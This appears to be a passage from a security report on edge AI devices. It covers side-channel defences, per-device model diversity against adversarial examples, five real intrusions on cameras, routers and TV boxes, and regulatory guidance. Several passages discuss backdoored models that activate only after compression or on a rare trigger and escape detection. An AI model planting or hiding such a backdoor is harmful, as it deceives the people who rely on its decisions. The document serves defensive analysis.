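*Masking* protects against side channels by splitting each secret value into random shares. Suppose a weight is 77 and the chip calculates with remainders after division by 256. It picks a random number, say 200, and stores 200 and 133, which add up to 333 and leave a remainder of 77. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each share separately and gets 600 and 399. These add up to 999, which leaves a remainder of 231, or 77 × 3. An attacker who measures only one of the shares sees a random number.

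Masking has to cover every step, including activation functions, where the chip can't process the shares separately as easily. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking multiplied the area-delay product (the chip's area times the time it takes) by 4.7 to 5.4. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites an earlier survey that found masking infeasible on microcontrollers.

Performing the calculations in a random order is cheaper, but researchers have recovered the order from side-channel recordings. Oesch and colleagues discuss another option, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. Consider two layers with a ReLU between them, a common function that replaces negative values with zero:

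$$h=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad z=Vh+c$$

Let *P* be a matrix that reorders the neurons, and let *D* be a diagonal matrix that multiplies each by a positive number. The device replaces its weights with

$$W'=DPW,\qquad b'=DPb,\qquad V'=VP^{\mathsf T}D^{-1}$$

Multiplying a number by a positive factor before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards, so the new hidden values are *h′* = *DPh*. The next layer then reverses the change:

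$$V'h'+c=VP^{\mathsf T}D^{-1}DPh+c=Vh+c$$

For example, suppose two neurons compute 2*x* − 1 and −*x* + 4, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 3 and 10 and adds them. For *x* = 3, the neurons give 5 and 1, and the result is 3 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 25. If we swap the neurons, then double the new first one and halve the new second one, they compute −2*x* + 8 and *x* − 0.5, and the next layer's weights become 5 and 6 to compensate. The neurons now give 2 and 2.5 for the same input, and the result is still 5 × 2 + 6 × 2.5 = 25.

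Repeatedly changing the values and positions of a model's weights hinders physical measurement because an attacker like the one in *BarraCUDA* has to combine many recordings of the same weight. On the Orin Nano, that took about 300,000 recordings on average. After each change, new recordings no longer match the earlier ones. Changing the weights only when the camera starts gives little protection, since the attacker can record for days between restarts. Changing them for every frame is much safer but uses more time and memory.

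The method doesn't stop adversarial examples, because both versions of the model give the same output for every possible input and so misclassify the same images. For the same reason, it doesn't stop a thief from training an imitation on the model's outputs.

The method doesn't suit every network. In an 8-bit model, doubling a weight of 100 gives 200, which exceeds the maximum of 127. Some mobile networks use ReLU6, which caps values at 6. Doubling 5 before ReLU6 gives 6, while doubling it afterwards gives 10, so the model's answers would change.

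### A different model on every device

To stop an adversarial example that works on one device from working on others, the maker has to give each device a model that computes a slightly different function. VeilNN, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested earlier, alters both the weights and the layout of a master model for each device. *Mind Your Boundaries*, by an overlapping team, describes a simpler method called BMO, which treats each row of weights as a vector and randomly changes its direction but not its length. The maker can do this once for each device, without retraining.

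| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | The attacker's chosen answer |
| Success on other devices, using one device's model | 45.5% | 24.0% |
| Success on devices, using the master model | 80.0% | 54.0%, even at the strongest setting |
| Average loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures | About 3.3 points | About 1.1 points |

BMO looks better, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Making another device give one particular wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer, so part of BMO's advantage may come from its stricter definition of success. BMO also worked less well on vision transformers than on other networks. In tests after 16-bit quantisation, it lost little of its effect at moderate settings, but many small cameras use 8 bits.

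In the earlier illustration, an adversarial pattern from a stolen model caused an expected 540 harmful decisions across the fleet. If its success rate fell in the same proportion as in these tests, that number would fall to about 246 with VeilNN and 130 with BMO. Both are still higher than the 60 for the attack on a single device.

The protection probably weakens as the attacker captures more cameras. If each camera's weights equal the master's plus independent random noise, averaging the weights of *k* cameras divides the noise by √*k*, so 25 stolen cameras would leave a fifth of it. The attacker would then nearly have the master model, against which both defences are much weaker. VeilNN makes this averaging harder by also changing the layout. Neither defence helps if the cameras share a signing key or the same firmware flaw.

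Giving each camera a different model also has drawbacks when nobody attacks. If accuracy fell by 1.08 percentage points and each camera handled 2,000 vehicles a day, each would make about 22 more mistakes daily, or 216,000 across 10,000 cameras. The few mistakes an attacker causes may do more harm because he chooses them, but the manufacturer would need a good reason to accept so many others. It would also have to test and update 10,000 different models, and a trial release on 100 cameras would no longer test the exact models running on the other 9,900.

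Both studies simulated the devices and used stored pictures, so the benefit of diversity for a real fleet is still untested. Oesch and colleagues propose extracting models from one or more devices, using the models to build attacks, and trying those attacks on devices the attacker has never seen. The results should show how the success rate changes with the number of devices captured.

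## Recorded attacks on edge devices, and what official guidance asks for

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually on their own devices. Criminals and other intruders have reached far more devices than any of those experiments, and five cases from 2021 to 2026 have enough published detail to compare. In all five, attackers got in through an ordinary software weakness or access that a manufacturer had built in, which fits the view that puts ordinary software first. The three attacks that lasted longest came through an update channel or from the factory, which also fits the view that early access gives an attacker the most reach and persistence.

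### The Verkada cameras

Verkada sells security cameras that customers manage through its cloud service. Its software detects people and lets customers search for faces, clothing colours and likely gender, as Fortune (2021) reported. In March 2021, intruders found a misconfigured support server open to the internet. Verkada's staff used the server to run maintenance scripts on customers' cameras, so it held administrator credentials. The intruders used those credentials to log into a support website and open the cameras as if they were the customers.

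Counts of the affected cameras differ because they measure different things. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada's *Summary* of the incident reports that the intruders could have viewed at most 4,530 cameras and ran commands on 25. In the formula for expected harm, *D* could be any of these numbers, depending on whether it counts the cameras the intruders could access, may have viewed or demonstrably controlled.

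The commands themselves did little. Cloudflare's *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* lists one, run on its San Francisco camera, that looked up the camera's public internet address. Still, someone who can run commands on a camera may also be able to replace its model. Verkada checked the firmware and system files on every device against the expected hashes, before and after restarting them all, and found no evidence of tampering. That check would have exposed a replaced model only if it covered the model's files, and Verkada doesn't specify in its account whether it did.

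The intruders used the AI to run 15 searches for images of people in five organisations. The formula would count no harm from these searches, because it counts only bad decisions by the device, and a model can work correctly while an unauthorised person is using it.

Cloudflare dates the first intrusion into its cameras to 14:51 UTC on 8 March. Verkada learned of the breach at about 18:00 the next day and shut the intruders out within two hours, so they had access for at least 27 hours.

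An earlier break-in at Verkada came closer to the models, reaching a legacy firmware build server. In December 2020, someone exploited a flaw in the server and installed Mirai, malware that floods other computers with traffic. Duo's *FTC*, an article on the later settlement, reports that Verkada didn't know until Amazon's cloud security staff noticed two weeks later. A build server can give an attacker control over the next release, but this intruder used it like any other hijacked computer. Because it was a legacy server, it may no longer have produced releases.

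### A vision library that mined cryptocurrency

Many developers train and run YOLO object detectors with the Python package ultralytics, which had almost 60 million downloads according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of it. For the first two, the attacker exploited a known flaw that made the project's automated build system run commands hidden in the names of proposed code changes.

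PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from the site that distributes the package, explains that these two versions came through the project's normal publishing process, so their provenance records were accurate even though the releases were malicious. This is a real case of the problem described earlier, in which a maker signs the output of a compromised build server. The attacker published the other two versions with an old access token that nobody had revoked. Those versions had no provenance records, which helped investigators tell the two methods apart.

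The attacker mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In the first two compromised versions, the added code ran when a user created a YOLO model, but it only downloaded and started the mining program. Some scanners flagged Ultralytics model files as malicious at the time, but Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, judged these warnings false alarms and found no sign of a tampered model.

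The attack probably did little to edge devices directly. The code in the first two versions had mining programs for Linux computers with Intel-compatible processors and for Macs with Apple's chips. A Raspberry Pi or a Jetson board runs Linux on an ARM processor, so it would not have received a mining program.

The danger to a device maker lay earlier, in the systems that build its software. The third version of the compromised library sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access tokens. The service that collected them kept only the first 100 requests, and Linux computers reached that limit in 43 seconds. Each run of the library made two requests, so Schulz and colleagues had data on 50 runs, 44 of which were other projects' automated build jobs on GitHub. An attacker could have used the same access to alter models.

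### Malware from updaters and factories

A car's head unit is the dashboard computer that handles music and navigation and partly controls some vehicle functions. In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky noticed an Android app with no user interface and traced it to head units that run DoFun firmware. The units' own update program had installed the app. According to Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car*, that program receives commands from a server, which can make it install apps the unit never had.

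The malware came from the same internet domain as those orders, though Kaspersky does not establish how the attackers got it there. It made money from fake ad clicks and *proxies*, which route strangers' internet traffic through the victim's connection. Dates in the download addresses run from November 2024 to June 2026, which suggests the channel delivered malware for about 19 months. DoFun told Kaspersky it had fixed the problem. Nobody has published a count of infected cars.

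Some devices are compromised before anyone buys them. In *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, Baines describes two implants (hidden remote-control programs) in an $88 router made by the Chinese company ZBT and sold under another name. One waits for commands from the internet, and the other fetches them from a server. In August 2026, Baines and his colleagues at the security company VulnCheck found 203 devices in 22 countries that responded the way the first implant does. They also registered an abandoned internet address that the second implant can use, and 392 devices contacted it, all but two of them in China.

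The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) reports that 203 devices answered a probe, which does not show that anyone had broken into them. ZBT said a third implant, which VulnCheck had disclosed earlier, was a support tool that nobody had used without permission. Baines replied that the company cannot know this, because outsiders could use the implants too.

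A router like this can serve as the gateway for a group of cameras. Whoever controls the second implant can redirect the traffic of every device behind the router, and could keep new models from reaching the cameras.

The largest case also began in a factory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) blames Videostrong, a maker of Android TV boxes, for building a hidden program into its own firmware and selling access to criminals. More than 1.3 million boxes became part of the resulting botnet, a network of devices under remote control. The customers used them mainly for advertising fraud and proxies. The program also turned up on telehealth devices and digital signs, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). (Google calls it a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a device.)

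The program passed Google's certification tests because it loaded its malicious code only after a box had started for the first time (IntelFusions, *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet*, 2026). A dormant model backdoor passes a scan in much the same way, because it becomes active only after the maker has compressed the model. If an owner deleted the program, the box reinstalled it at the next restart. Google and its partners cut off the control servers in late October 2026, but the program is still on the boxes and owners can't remove it themselves.

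| Case | Way in | Devices | Duration | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkada, 2021 | Credentials on an exposed support server | Over 150,000 within reach, at most 4,530 viewed | At least 27 hours | Used for searches, no sign of changes |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | The project's build system, then an old token | Unknown number of computers and build jobs | Over 12 hours online in total | No sign of changes |
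| Car head units, 2026 | The vendor's update program | Unknown | About 19 months | No known changes |
| ZBT routers, 2026 | Factory firmware | 203 and 392 found by two methods | Since at least 2019 | No known changes |
| Android TV boxes, 2026 | Factory firmware | Over 1.3 million | Several years | No known changes |

### What the cases support

None of these attackers needed to know anything about machine learning, which is good evidence for the third view's claim about how attackers get in. The five cases are weaker evidence about what attackers would do to a model, because a router or TV box may not run one. They are also not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all attacks involve models.

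They support the first view more than their methods suggest. Verkada's intruders lost their access within hours of discovery, whereas Videostrong's program has lasted longer than its own control servers. The difference is due to write access, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would expect, because whoever writes the factory firmware decides what the device restores after every restart.

The router case also fits the device-first view. The first implant accepts a command only with a checksum made from a secret key, but every copy uses the same key. Baines found the key by studying one router, and anyone else who did so could command every internet-reachable router with that implant. A shared key caused the same problem in the Philips lamps.

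### Whether anyone would notice a tampered model

Supporters of the other two views can reply that the record contains no model tampering because hardly anyone would notice it. Conventional signs exposed these attacks. Google's cloud notebook service banned people who had installed the Ultralytics package because the mining looked like abuse. Kaspersky noticed an app with no interface. Cloudflare first heard of the Verkada breach from a reporter.

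A backdoored vehicle detector leaves no such traces, because it runs no extra program, contacts no unfamiliar server and uses no more power than a clean one. In the earlier illustration, a successful backdoor with a rare trigger causes about nine wrong decisions a day across the fleet, out of about 20 million passing vehicles.

How much an empty record shows therefore depends on the chance *u* that a case becomes public. If attackers had tampered with models in *N* separate cases, the chance that none became public would be

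$$(1-u)^N$$

If *u* is 50%, the chance that even five cases would all stay hidden is only about 3%, so an empty record would be strong evidence that such attacks are rare. If *u* is 1%, the chance that 100 cases would all stay hidden is about 37%. Nobody knows *u*, but for a backdoor with a rare trigger it is probably closer to 1% than to 50%.

This reply weakens the record as evidence but doesn't show that tampering is common, since the record would look the same if nobody had ever tried it. The attackers' motives also help a little in judging how common it is. The groups behind the TV boxes and head units could install whatever they liked. They chose advertising fraud and proxies, which earn money from every device regardless of what its model does, whereas making a detector miss a van earns them nothing.

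Someone who needs one particular wrong decision, such as a state or a smuggler who has to pass a certain camera, has more use for a tampered model than a gang that sells proxies by the thousand, and more reason to stay hidden. Recorded crimes provide little evidence about such attackers, so the third view is better supported for attacks that make money by compromising many devices than for attacks on a chosen target.

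The record of attacks would be more informative if investigators checked models after a break-in. In the Ultralytics case, Schulz and colleagues asked whether the attack involved a malicious model. Verkada's check of every device is a useful example for camera makers if it covers the model, the thresholds and the pre-processing code, though it would still miss a backdoor in an official release.

### The ten Canadian controls

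The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI on edge devices took effect in July 2026 and contains ten controls. The last column of the table lists measures that make sense only for a device with a model, or that mainly test how a model behaves.

| Control | Ordinary security measures | Measures specific to models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-based detection | Watch programs and network traffic, isolate suspicious devices | Alerts for shifts in the model's outputs or how often it runs |
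| Continuous monitoring | Collect logins, errors and connection problems | Track confidence scores and drift |
| Asset inventory | List each system, its purpose and the effects of failure | None |
| Supply chain | List software components, allow only signed software | Record models and datasets, vet pretrained models |
| Machine identities | Short-lived credentials with minimal rights | None |
| Disposal | Wipe retired devices, destroy keys | None |
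| Hardening | Secure start-up, encryption, signatures | Test deceptive inputs and spoofed sensor data |
| Privacy | Map data flows, encrypt and minimise data | None |
| Links to physical equipment | Separate networks, independent emergency stops | Test the AI under adversarial conditions |
| Human oversight | Shutdown switches, tamper-resistant logs, operator training | None |

Five of the ten controls are ordinary security measures applied to devices that contain AI. The other five combine ordinary measures with some specific to models. This division is a matter of judgement. The inventory control, for instance, specifically covers AI systems, but a factory could make the same list for any automated equipment.

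These priorities fit the third view best. Several measures also fit the device-first view, such as encrypting each model so that it runs only on its own device, and wiping lost units remotely. The guidance addresses the first view least. The Centre asks organisations to check pretrained models through supplier reviews, vulnerability checks, and hashes or signatures, none of which reveals a backdoor planted by the supplier. No control covers filtering training data for poisoned samples or comparing a converted model with the original.

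That gap may reflect the Centre's audience more than the level of risk. The Centre writes for the managers and analysts who secure deployments, and a city that buys street cameras has no access to the maker's training data. A camera maker that follows all ten controls would still need the data filters, backdoor scans and conversion checks described earlier.

The controls would have helped in most of the five cases. Short-lived credentials might have made Verkada's support server less useful to attackers. The Centre advises small organisations to quarantine any device that makes unexpected outbound connections, which could have caught the TV boxes, the head units and the second router implant. A component list would have shown developers which products used a compromised Ultralytics version, and PyPI also advises developers to pin the exact version and hash of every package they build with.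 Signature checks would not have prevented the Videostrong case, because the manufacturer wrote the firmware itself.

The Centre also gives an example of the threshold attack described under pre-processing, in which an attacker raises a pressure alarm's trigger point from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The remedy is to protect such settings as carefully as the model's weights.

For organisations that don't know where to start, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests taking one real device and answering four questions. For the pole-mounted camera, the answers might be these:

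- The camera decides by itself which vehicles to report.
- The scene, the pre-processing settings, the weights and the confidence threshold influence that decision.
- If it fails, the police miss a wanted car or stop an innocent driver.
- The fallback is an officer who looks at the picture before acting.

The last answer is the most useful. An officer can catch a false alert but won't see a car that the camera never reported, so the operator would need another way to catch missed vehicles, such as comparing counts with a neighbouring camera. For equipment that moves or heats things, the Centre wants a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a spring that returns a valve to its safe position. It also refers readers to US principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment.

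### What makers have to report and repair

Regulators have so far pressed device makers mainly on ordinary security. The FTC's case against Verkada alleged weak password rules, poor encryption and missing network controls. The settlement requires a full security programme with outside audits. Verkada also agreed to pay $2.95 million to settle a separate claim that its marketing emails broke anti-spam law. It disputes the allegations.

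The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell these products in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and incidents that severely affect a product's security, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

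| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting platform was live by mid-September. The rest of the Act applies from December 2027. Brombach (2026) calls the notifications public in *CRA Reporting*, but ENISA describes a confidential system that sends them to national response teams and to the agency itself. Researchers studying how often attackers tamper with models will therefore not automatically see the reports.

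The reporting duty fits the third view because it centres on exploited flaws in products. It could also cover a tampered model, because ENISA counts damage to a product's integrity among severe incidents. But the reporting deadline runs only from when the maker becomes aware of the problem, so a backdoor that nobody notices is never reported. The duty also relies on makers to be honest. If Google is right about Videostrong, that company would have had to report itself.

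Brombach explains that an incident confined to a maker's development environment counts only if it leads, or could lead, to a compromise of products in use. Under that reading, a maker that found Mirai on its firmware build server today would have to work out within a day whether the intruder could have altered a release. If the server also held the model and the conversion tools, the maker would have to check those too.
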